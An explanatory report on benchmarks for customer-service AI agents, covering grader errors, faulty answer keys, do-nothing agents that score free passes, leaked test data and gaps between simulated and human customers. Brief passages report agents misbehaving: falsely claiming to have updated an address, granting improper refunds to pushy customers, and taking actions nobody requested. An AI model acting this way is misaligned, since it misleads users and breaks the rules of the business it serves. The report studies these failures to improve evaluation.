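Sierra's May blog post, *τ-knowledge*, compares 11 model variants that could choose among three ways of searching. In March, switching search methods had changed GPT-5.2's score by only about two points, so most of the 12-point rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 probably reflects a better model. GPT-5.5 also made fewer and more precise searches, 9.1 per task compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5's pass^4 was 20.6%.

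The December figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by a company that tests models independently. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs each of the 97 tasks five times, and GPT-5.4 Mini both simulates the customer and judges any requirements written in plain language. In Sierra's March experiments, GPT-5.2 simulated the customer. Artificial Analysis also uses version 1.0.1 of the tasks and grader, which it adopted in August. The new grader fixes errors in how the old one scored agents that recovered from a problem partway through (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

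The new version may account for much of the rise. In August, Pinecone (2026), a company that sells search software, reported that GPT-5.5 had a score of 46.4% on Sierra's own leaderboard, 9 points more than Sierra had reported in May. Pinecone doesn't explain the difference, but the corrected tasks and grader are the most likely reason. If so, models have improved since March, but by less than the 26 points between the first and last rows.

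The top scores on the December leaderboard are also very close. Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. With 97 tasks and five trials each, the gap between first and third place is about 4 successes out of 485. The standard error could be as large as 5 points, so the scores are very little evidence of which of the three is best. Pinecone advertises a "top score" of 47.4% for GPT-5.5 with its product, which is one point above GPT-5.5 without it, a difference also too small to mean much. The lower cost it reports, $0.52 per task instead of $2.00, would be a better reason to buy the product.

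Agents with similar pass rates can also differ in speed. In Sierra's March tests, GPT-5.2 with the command line took about nine times as long per task as Claude Opus 4.5 for nearly the same score. Pass rates don't measure this delay, which a customer waiting for a reply would notice.

### The same tasks over the phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 airline, shop and telecom tasks into phone calls. The databases, rules and customers' goals stay the same. A language model still writes the customer's lines, but speech software reads them aloud, and the agent has to listen and talk at the same time.

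The simulation controls timing by dividing each call into slices of 200 milliseconds. In every slice, the agent and the caller exchange exactly that much audio, so either can interrupt the other. The simulation's clock doesn't have to match real time, so the model behind the caller can take several seconds to decide whether to interrupt without creating a pause in the call.

Ray and colleagues compare two conditions. In the *clean* condition, the caller has an American accent and never interrupts, and there is no background noise, though the audio is still phone quality. In the *realistic* condition, callers have a range of accents and may be on a noisy street, and parts of the audio drop out. Callers also cough, interrupt, say "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking, or say "hold on" to somebody else in the room.

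| Agent | Text | Clean call | Realistic call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's voice agent | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's voice agent | – | 31% | 26% |

The 34-point gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent on clean calls reflects differences between the models as well as the effect of speech. GPT-5 can reason at length before it replies, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or so. The best voice agent's score on clean calls was only 3 points below that of GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it replies. The drop from clean to realistic calls, which ranged from 5 to 14 points, is easier to interpret because the model stays the same.

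On the shop tasks, Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately. Accents lowered the average score by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely between agents, with xAI's losing 18 points and Google's losing 1. The accents came from speech software, so the result may not carry over exactly to real people. Still, a company with customers from many countries would have good reason to test accents separately, because an agent with an acceptable overall pass rate could fail one group of callers far more often than another.

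Two annotators read 91 failed calls, all on tasks that agents had completed under easier conditions. They attributed 77 of the failures to the agent and the rest to the simulated caller. Faulty reasoning was slightly more common than mishearing (29 calls against 26), but mishearing caused problems earlier in the call. An agent that couldn't make out a name or email address, even when it was spelled letter by letter, couldn't identify the caller and so couldn't do the rest of the task. In another call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" but had changed nothing.

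The voice models in these tests came out between December 2025 and February 2026, so current ones may well do better. The simulated caller receives a transcript of the agent's words, so unclear speech doesn't hurt the agent as it would in a real call. The annotators found the agents' speech intelligible in all 91 calls, which suggests that this made little difference here.

### Fixed scripts and forbidden events

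A simulated customer adds randomness and occasional errors. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard avoids both by using user messages written in advance. The agent gets the first message, makes any number of tool calls, and then gets the second message regardless of what it did. Every model therefore gets the same user messages, and there is no second model to pay for.

But a scripted user can't react to what the agent says. It won't answer a sensible question that the script's author didn't expect, or accept an offer that the rules forbid. The test can therefore measure whether an agent keeps track of earlier requests and calls the right functions, but not whether it gets the missing facts out of a customer who says little, which is much of the difficulty in the airline tasks.

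ToolSandbox, a benchmark published by Apple researchers in 2024, keeps the simulated user but changes the grading. It defines *milestones*, events that must occur during a trial, and *minefields*, events that must not. Some milestones have to occur in a certain order. Suppose a user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The milestones might be turning on the service and finding the right contact, in either order, and then sending the message. An agent that completes only some milestones gets partial credit, and one that triggers a minefield gets zero.

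This catches mistakes that leave no trace in the final database. For example, an airline could set a milestone requiring the customer to say "yes" before the agent cancels her ticket, and an agent that cancels without asking would lose marks. But the test's designers have to anticipate what agents will do. They may leave a harmful action off the list of minefields, or set a milestone that a good solution skips.

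### Business software

Thinkingbox, the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, covers five businesses: a shop, a travel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The simulated user opens with a fixed request and reveals further facts only if the agent asks for them. In one consulting task, an employee wants to enrol in her remaining onboarding courses. The agent has to find out which courses she already has, add only the missing ones, and leave the support ticket open until she has finished them. The agent fails the task if it enrols her in a course twice or closes the ticket early.

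Each task has its own checks on the final records and any side effects. Thirty of the 507 tasks also have requirements for the agent's last message, such as keeping something confidential. As in τ-bench, one failed check is enough to fail the task.

Running each task 20 times shows differences between models that a single pass rate hides. Claude Opus 5 had a pass rate of 66.5% and the open model Kimi-K3 had 57.4%, a gap of 9 points. On pass^20, the share of tasks passed in all 20 trials, the gap was 30 points (47.5% against 17.6%). Most of Kimi-K3's successes came on tasks that it sometimes failed. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials but only 10.9% every time. Many failed trials ended without any error, after individually valid tool calls, so a company that monitors its agent by counting error messages would miss these failures.

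With three trials per task, the two metrics also limit what the ordinary pass rate can be. Suppose an agent scores 88% on pass@3 and 58% on pass^3. Then it both passed and failed at least once on 30% of the tasks. It passed one or two of the three trials on each of those tasks, so its pass rate must lie between 68% and 78%. Somebody who saw only the 88% could easily overestimate how often the agent succeeds on the first attempt.

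In AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier, the agent works alone in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis runs a version that sorts the checks into *objectives*, which the agent has to bring about, and *guardrails*, which hold at the start and must not be broken by the agent. An agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

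### Which mistakes a grader can catch

Suppose a customer's phone has no service because airplane mode is on. The agent tells her how to turn airplane mode off, which solves the problem. It then switches on roaming, which she didn't ask for and may have to pay for.

The telecom grader of τ²-bench checks only assertions about the final state, so this agent passes if the only assertion is that the phone has service. It would fail if the grader compared its whole database with an answer key, as in the airline tasks and most of the banking tasks, because the roaming setting differs from the key. Sierra reports that this kind of mistake is common in the banking tasks, where many models did what the customer wanted and then did something extra, such as filing a fraud report in addition to ordering a replacement card.

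Comparing the whole database also fails agents for harmless changes that aren't in the answer key. Assertions allow several good endings but, like guardrails and minefields, catch only the damage that somebody thought to check for. Each guardrail or minefield has a name, though, so a company can count unauthorised refunds separately from cases where the agent merely fails to help. A failed database comparison scores both as zero, so somebody has to look at what changed to tell them apart.

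Even the same tasks can have different graders. Barres and colleagues judge the telecom tasks by assertions alone, while according to Inspect Evals, its version also requires the correct tool calls. Anyone setting a pass-rate threshold therefore needs to know which grader produced the pass rate.

The table below compares the designs. A dash means that the benchmark's main score doesn't depend on repeated trials.

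| Benchmark | User | Grading | Tasks | Trials per task | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | simulated, with 30 phone tools | assertions about the final state | 114 | 4 | the customer's problem is solved |
| τ³-bench, banking | simulated, partly by if-then rules | mostly final database against a key | 97 | 4 (Sierra), 5 (Artificial Analysis) | the bank's records are exactly right |
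| τ-Voice | simulated caller with synthetic speech | as for the text tasks, but a model checks the agent's statements | 278 | 1, or 2 for the shop | the text task succeeds over the phone |
| ToolSandbox | simulated | milestones and minefields | 1,032 | – | no single pass mark; partial credit, or zero after a forbidden event |
| Berkeley leaderboard, multi-turn | fixed script | state and required results after each turn | 800 | – | every turn matches the reference |
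| Thinkingbox | simulated, reveals facts when asked | checks on records and side effects, sometimes on the last message | 507 | 20 | every check holds |
| AutomationBench, as run by Artificial Analysis | none | objectives and guardrails | 657 | 1 | no single pass mark; share of objectives, or zero after a broken guardrail |

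## Audits of the airline tasks: wrong answer keys and free passes

Since 2025, several groups have audited τ-bench's 50 airline tasks one by one. Some looked for wrong answer keys, which fail an agent that did the right thing, and others for free passes, which reward an agent that did nothing useful. Both were common, and repairing some of the wrong keys created new free passes.

### The agent that does nothing

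Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. Its airline score is higher than that of any of the twelve models Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, the best of which, GPT-4o, passed 35.2%.

The free passes come from tasks in which the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that looks up the booking, explains the rule and keeps refusing leaves it unchanged, but so does an agent that ignores the customer. If the answer key doesn't require the agent to say anything specific, both agents score 1.

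Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that prints the whole database into the chat. It passes one more airline task and about four more shop tasks, for totals of 40% and 9.6%, because the text the grader searches for appears word for word in the database.

These tasks are a real test for an agent that acts. GPT-4o scored below the 38% it would have earned from them alone by refusing correctly every time, so it must have given in to some customers or changed something by mistake. But the refusal tasks make a pass rate hard to interpret. An agent that refuses correctly on all 19 and passes half of the other 31 has a pass rate of 69%, although it completes only half of the jobs that involve changing a booking. A company can find out how many of its own tasks an agent can pass without acting by scoring an agent that does nothing, which requires no model.

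### Twenty-four wrong answer keys

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied which of an agent's actions lead to failure and found that some failures weren't the agent's fault. The Amazon team then reviewed every task by hand and corrected the answer keys of 24 airline tasks. They estimate that the errors had limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks.

In one of the 24, a customer called Ethan Martin complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy lets an agent offer a travel certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The original key included a $150 certificate anyway, and Cuadron and colleagues removed it. Other keys listed the wrong passengers on a ticket or included charges for bags that should have been free. In the shop tasks, one key included exchanging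 an item for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbid.

Some answer keys were too narrow. One accepted a new booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free ones. Cuadron and colleagues found that the customer's instructions lacked necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards to use, in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks.

The 24 corrections vary in importance. One only deletes lookups, searches and a calculation from the answer key, which can't affect scores when the grader compares final databases. At least one other is debatable. In the corrected version, the agent cancels a booking because the customer says someone approved the cancellation by phone. Phone approval is not one of the four grounds for cancellation in the airline's policy, so the original key, in which the booking was kept, may have been right.

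Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions, three times each:

| Model | Airline, original → corrected | Shop, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 78.9% | 77.1% → 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 72.1% | 73.3% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% → 58.5% | 64.3% → 66.9% |

After the team rewrote the answer keys and the instructions, GPT-5 rose 34 points on the airline tasks, from last place to first. With only 50 tasks, the gap of 4 or 6 points that had put it last could easily be chance, but a 34-point rise is unlikely to be. Some of the rise probably comes from the clearer instructions rather than the new keys.

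The faulty tasks can also distort decisions about how to build an agent. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and has the customer confirm each change to the database. It raised GPT-5's airline score by 17 points on the original tasks but only 3 on the corrected ones. The paper describes the gains as consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but among the airline results this holds only for the other two models. A company that tested the safeguard only on the original tasks would have greatly overestimated how much it helps GPT-5.

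### Reading the logs

A log records every message, tool call and result in a trial. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used logs from 13 agents to audit the same 50 tasks. They began with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively badly. Language models then read failed trials, along with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent had really made a mistake. Finally, the researchers checked every task themselves.

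The auditors found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database, a tool or the grading had an error. The agents' average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 in which the auditors found no faults.

Kirgis and colleagues finished their audit before learning of Amazon's, so the overlap between the two is informative. Twenty tasks are on both lists, whereas two random lists of the same lengths would share about 12. The auditors disagree about nine tasks, which shows that careful reviewers can still reach different conclusions. The language models flagged more tasks than the researchers did. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers judged faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. The models are therefore useful for a first pass, as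 long as a person checks what they flag.

The models looked for faults only in failed trials, so they could find good work that the grader had marked as a failure, but not bad work that it had passed. Leaving out the tasks they helped to identify therefore raises scores and may not reduce the free passes. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the rules, so an agent that does nothing might score even higher on those 25 tasks than on the full set.

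Grader errors also show up in the logs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a trial in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost in total. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It also makes all five expected tool calls, and its database matches the answer key. But the agent fails because the grader searches its messages for "1628", a total that includes the reservations she asked to cancel.

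A grader can also reject the right value because of its format. Kirgis and colleagues found that type errors caused the grader to mark correct actions as wrong in two of the airline tasks. For example, if one record stores a quantity as the number 2 and another stores it as the text "2", a program that tests for exact equality treats them as different.

Even when the grader is right, the logs show what a pass rate leaves out. In the 13 tasks with pushy customers, Kirgis and colleagues counted how often an agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly the same pass^5. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind Princeton's older leaderboard, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, which counts the same in the pass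 rate as booking nothing.

### Leaked examples and training data

The same project found that a "few-shot" scaffold in τ-bench's official code leaked test data. The scaffold's prompt shows the model worked examples before it starts, and some of these were test tasks. The Princeton team discovered this by analysing logs after it had finished testing an agent that used the scaffold. In December 2025, it removed the agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline*, its public leaderboard. The scores alone would not have revealed the leak, because seeing some of the answers can raise an agent's score just as greater ability can.

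Sierra published the tasks along with their answer keys, so newer models may also have trained on them, in which case their scores would partly measure memory. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers guard against this, and the Princeton team encrypts the logs it publishes.

Wrong answer keys can be used as a crude test of whether a model has memorised the answers. A model that reproduces an error that following the rules would not produce, such as putting the wrong passenger on a ticket, has probably memorised the key. A low score on faulty tasks is weaker evidence that a model has not memorised answers, since it could have memorised some and not others. A company can avoid this problem by writing its own tasks and keeping them private.

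### The rules stayed ambiguous

In March 2026, Sierra changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks for τ³-bench. It edited customers' instructions, answer keys and the statements that the grader checks, but left the airline's and the shop's policy documents unchanged. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, a September 2026 study by Hongliu Cao of the travel technology company Amadeus, compares the two versions of the benchmark. It argues that Sierra's edits left an underlying cause in place, because some tasks had gone wrong only where the policy allows more than one reasonable reading.

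Cao counts Ethan Martin's task among these. Cuadron and colleagues took a sentence in the policy to mean that an agent must change or cancel the booking before it offers a certificate. But the sentence could also describe the usual order of events, and the original key evidently follows that reading. Cao ran three models four times each on the original task, and all 12 trials failed. In one trial, GPT-5 decided that a certificate required a change, so it changed Ethan's flights and then issued a $150 certificate. The trial failed because the key included the certificate but not the change.

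Sierra took the certificate out of the key. That removed an unfair failure but also made the unchanged database the correct answer, so an agent that does nothing now passes Ethan's task. Repairs like this probably help explain why the number of free passes has grown. *Veritas*, a November 2026 paper on building graders automatically, identifies 24 airline tasks on which the grader scores doing nothing the same as a correct trial, up from the 19 that Zhu and colleagues counted in 2025.

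Two other tasks involve the workaround that Claude Opus 4.5 found for the ban on changing basic economy flights. The policy says that any reservation "can change cabin without changing the flights", but doesn't say whether a customer who upgrades to economy may then change the flight. In one task, Ivan Rossi wants to switch to a nonstop flight, and the correct answer is to upgrade him and then change the flight. In the other, a customer with a family emergency wants to fly on a different date, and the correct answer is to refuse.

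Sierra kept both answers and rewrote the customers' instructions. Ivan now asks for the upgrade first, and the other customer refuses one "under NO circumstances". Sierra's other repairs to ambiguous tasks are similar. In some, the customer asks for the disputed workaround or rules it out. In others, such as Ethan's, the customer wants something that leads to the same answer under either reading of the rule.

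Sierra's answers for the two basic economy tasks, which Cao describes as opposite positions on the same clause, can be reconciled under the new instructions by a rule that lets customers upgrade first if they ask to. But the policy document doesn't contain this rule, so the next person to write a task, perhaps about a customer who would accept an upgrade if the agent suggested it, has to guess. Cao proposes adding one sentence telling agents not to suggest an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it.

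Sierra's method requires less rechecking, because an edit to one customer's instructions affects only one task. A new sentence in the policy applies to every task, so somebody would have to recheck all 50 answer keys. But a business can't rewrite what its customers want, so it has to fix the policy.

GPT-5 passed 32% of its trials on the seven airline tasks with ambiguous rules and 65% on the other 43 tasks. The gap was only about 5 points for each of the other two models. These figures are rough, since each model had only 28 trials on the seven tasks, but they suggest that ambiguity can lower a strong agent's score more than a weak one's and so hide part of the strong agent's lead.

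Cao also found two ambiguities in the shop's policy, but neither affected any scores. The shop's tools check more of the rules, including the limit of one change per order, so an agent can't act on a wrong reading of them. A business can also deal with an unclear rule this way, by deciding what it means and building that meaning into the tool.

### The full set, the clean set and the threshold

Cuadron and colleagues and Sierra repaired faulty tasks, while Princeton left them out, keeping a clean set of 26. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this clean set. The averages below come from Princeton's results for all 50 tasks and for the clean 26. GPT-5.2's scores come from two pages of the same site, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* for the full set and its counterpart for the clean set.

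| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning effort | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Average of 13 agents | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |

GPT-5.2's two scores imply that it passed only about 34% of its trials on the excluded tasks. Wrong keys may not explain the whole difference, because the excluded tasks may also have included some of the hardest. Tasks with several bookings and payment methods give both the designer and the agent more chances to make a mistake. Scores on the clean set are also less precise. With only 26 tasks, the standard error of a score near 80% can be almost 8 points, compared with less than 6 for 50 tasks.

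Suppose the airline's manager keeps the threshold of 75%. The wrong keys limited the attainable score on the original tasks to about 70%, so even an excellent agent would have missed the threshold. GPT-5 would have missed it by 30 points on the original tasks, but the same model would have passed on the versions that Cuadron and colleagues corrected.

Because 24 of the 50 tasks are free passes, an agent that does nothing scores 48%. An agent that refuses correctly on all 24 needs to pass only 52% of the other tasks to reach 75% overall. The manager might have chosen a 75% threshold expecting the agent to complete three out of four legitimate requests, but an agent that completes just over half would meet it.

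It is better to report separate pass rates for tasks in which the agent should change something and tasks in which it should not, and to set a threshold for each. Subtracting the floor from every score wouldn't solve the problem, because real agents sometimes fail the refusal tasks. A low score on tasks that require a change means that customers don't get what they are entitled to. An agent that scores low on the refusal tasks gives away refunds or changes bookings against the rules.

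The manager also needs to state which version of the tasks each threshold applies to. When a new version comes out, the manager can run the agent already in service on both versions. If it scores 15 points higher on the new one, the tasks or the grader have become easier to pass, and a new agent that scores 15 points above the old threshold may be no better than the current one.

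## Replacing the simulated customers with 451 people

Repairing an answer key changes which trials pass, but the customer in every trial is still a language model following written instructions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people play the customers in all 165 of τ-bench's original tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with a simulator.

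### The experiment

The participants lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. They read a task's instructions in a side panel, chatted with the agent, and typed a stop command when the task seemed finished. They then answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and how efficient, smooth and human-like it had been.

Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, for 495 conversations. Comparing the groups shows how much people differ from one another, and no simulator can realistically be expected to match people more closely than the groups match each other.

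Crowd workers don't always try, so the researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each participant had played the role properly and answered the survey carefully, and kept only the conversations that passed. They tested this filter on 51 conversations that one of them had labelled. It accepted 34 of the 40 good conversations and 2 of the 11 bad ones. Some of the people it removed may have misread their instructions or lost patience, as real customers do, so the remaining participants may be more careful than the public.

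### Six measures and one index

Four of the measures describe how the customer behaves:

- *Communication style* covers the length, variety and politeness of messages.
- *Information* covers how much the customer says at the start, and how many order numbers and other identifiers each message contains.
- *Clarification* covers questions, doubts and expressions of certainty.
- *Reaction to errors* covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

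A program counts these features by matching words and patterns. If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, the simulator's score on it is

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two values are equal. For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7. Word matching is crude, and the program counts an accusation whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

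*Outcome calibration* concerns the agent's success. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty, which they defined as the agent's average success over all the simulators. The calibration error is

error = Σ (share of tasks in the bin) × |success with the simulator − success with people|

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent passes 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones with a simulator, but 80% and 40% with people. Its overall pass rate is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.10 because it averages the size of the gap in each bin, so the two gaps don't cancel out.

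The last measure compares *ratings*. A model and the participants answered the same survey about the same conversations, and the score falls from 100 as their answers differ more. The User-Sim Index averages all six measures, after the calibration error is subtracted from 1 and multiplied by 100 to make it a score.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
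|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (best index) | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B (trained to play users) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
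| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

The simulators differ from people most in style, where none scored above 61. A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate customers better. Claude Opus 4, for example, has an index of 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini has 72.1.

The index is also a poor guide for anyone who mainly wants an accurate pass rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes nothing like a person, but its calibration error is no larger than the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 has the fourth-best index, but its calibration error is twice as large.

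Simulators are also poor substitutes for people in customer surveys. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale than people did, although it was slightly stricter in judging whether the agent had finished the task.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it failed successful, and 33% of those it passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the grader measures something largely unrelated to the quality people perceive. The grader can still be right when people disagree with it, because customers can't see the database or check the policy, and may give an excellent rating to an agent that grants a forbidden refund. But some of the disagreement probably comes from errors in the original tasks' answer keys, which the study left unchanged.

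### An easier customer

The agent's success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, by up to 14.2 points. It was lower with all four models that researchers had trained to play users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the trained models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, and those models' low indexes support that explanation. The 77.8% is the highest of many results, so luck may have raised it a little. Still, the airline's manager, whose threshold is 75%, would release this agent after testing it with the most favourable simulator but reject it after testing it with people.

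Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report larger differences for an agent based on GPT-5.5:

| Customer | Agent's success | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.6% | – |
| Three leading commercial models | 82.4% to 84.4% | +18.8 to +20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without special training | 48.7% | −14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without special training | 47.6% | −16.0 |

The human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. If it comes from their data, part of the 19-to-21-point difference reflects a stronger agent rather than an easier customer. The comparison between simulators, which doesn't depend on the human figure, shows a gap of almost 37 points for the same agent.

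Two conversations about a faulty air purifier show how a simulator can make the agent's job easier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave its name and postcode in a full sentence and said it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order, and the simulator confirmed the return and chose where the refund should go, all in three turns. A person with the same instructions typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent's lookup failed. The person then tried a user ID, couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. Each extra turn gives the agent another chance to misunderstand something.

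Simulators also help the agent by being agreeable. When the agent opened the wrong reservation in an airline task, the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help, and offered to start with a different booking.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to this combination of cooperation and early information. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, cast doubt on the role of early information. They compared conversations in which a simulator gave information before the agent asked for it with conversations in which it waited. On average, the agent's pass rate was about 4 points lower when the simulator gave information early, though the direction of the difference varied across simulators and businesses. In successful trials, early information saved the agent about one tool call, but it probably doesn't explain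 a gap of 14 points on its own.

### Difficult tasks and different dialects

People's own mistakes may explain more of the gap. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment with shop customers from four countries and an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They held the customer alone responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. People misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them.

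Some of these mistakes come from the experiment itself. A participant who forgets to ask for the second exchange in the instructions fails the task, because the answer key contains both. Real customers don't work from instructions and know what they want, though they may explain it badly. The success rates with people in both studies may therefore be lower than the same agents would achieve with real customers.

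Seshadri and colleagues also ran all 115 shop tasks with four different simulators. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a range of about 9 points from changing only the simulated customer.

For the experiment with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks based on earlier runs in which GPT-4o had played both agent and customer five times on every task. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants from the United States it was 45.2%. Although the averages were close, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times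 out of five.

The result for the hardest tasks needs some caution, because an agent with a 20% chance of passing a task fails it five times in a row about one time in three. If the researchers had rerun the tasks with no successes using the same simulator, the agent would probably have passed some of them too. When they told the simulator to be less polite and reran it, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance, though it is based on only three tasks.

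The simulator represented some groups of people much worse than others:

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
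| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The 11-point difference in success between the two American dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent put wrong details into tool calls in 39% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25% for speakers of Standard American English. The first group was Black and the second was White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Among people over 55, the difference in success was 19 points, but only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

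### How often simulators make mistakes

A simulated customer can also make a task harder by losing track of its assigned goal or ending the conversation too early. Published error rates for simulated customers range from 2% to 47%, partly because researchers counted different things.

| | Yao and colleagues | Barres and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations read | 50 failed airline trials for each of four versions of the simulator | 100 airline, 50 shop and 50 telecom conversations, whether or not they failed |
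| What counted as an error | the customer caused the failure | any departure from the customer's rules or instructions |
| Errors | 2% to 4% of failures | 47% of airline, 40% of shop and 16% of telecom conversations |
| Errors that made success impossible | all of them | 13% of airline, 12% of shop and 6% of telecom conversations |

Most of the errors Barres and colleagues found were harmless. In the shop, 11 of the 20 broke the conversation format, for example by combining a message and a tool call in one turn. Yao and colleagues would not have counted these, because they looked only for the causes of failures.

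The critical errors are harder to reconcile. In one, a simulator confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change. Barres and colleagues found 13 critical errors in 100 airline conversations. Their agent, based on GPT-4.1, failed about 44% of its airline trials, so these errors would account for roughly 30% of the failures. The same calculation for the shop gives almost half, and both shares are far above 4%.

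The two teams also read the conversations differently. Yao and colleagues looked for the cause of each failure, and the agent, which failed about two thirds of its airline trials, had usually made a mistake that could explain it. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check every customer message against the instructions, which makes it easier to notice when the simulator left out something the customer wanted. The teams also used different models and versions of the tasks. Seshadri and colleagues attribute 40% of failures to simulated customers, which is much closer to the later counts, so a company should not assume that its simulator causes only 4% of failures.

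These errors lower the pass rate, while cooperative behaviour seems to raise it, so a simulator with both faults could match the human success rate by accident.

### Attempts to repair the simulator

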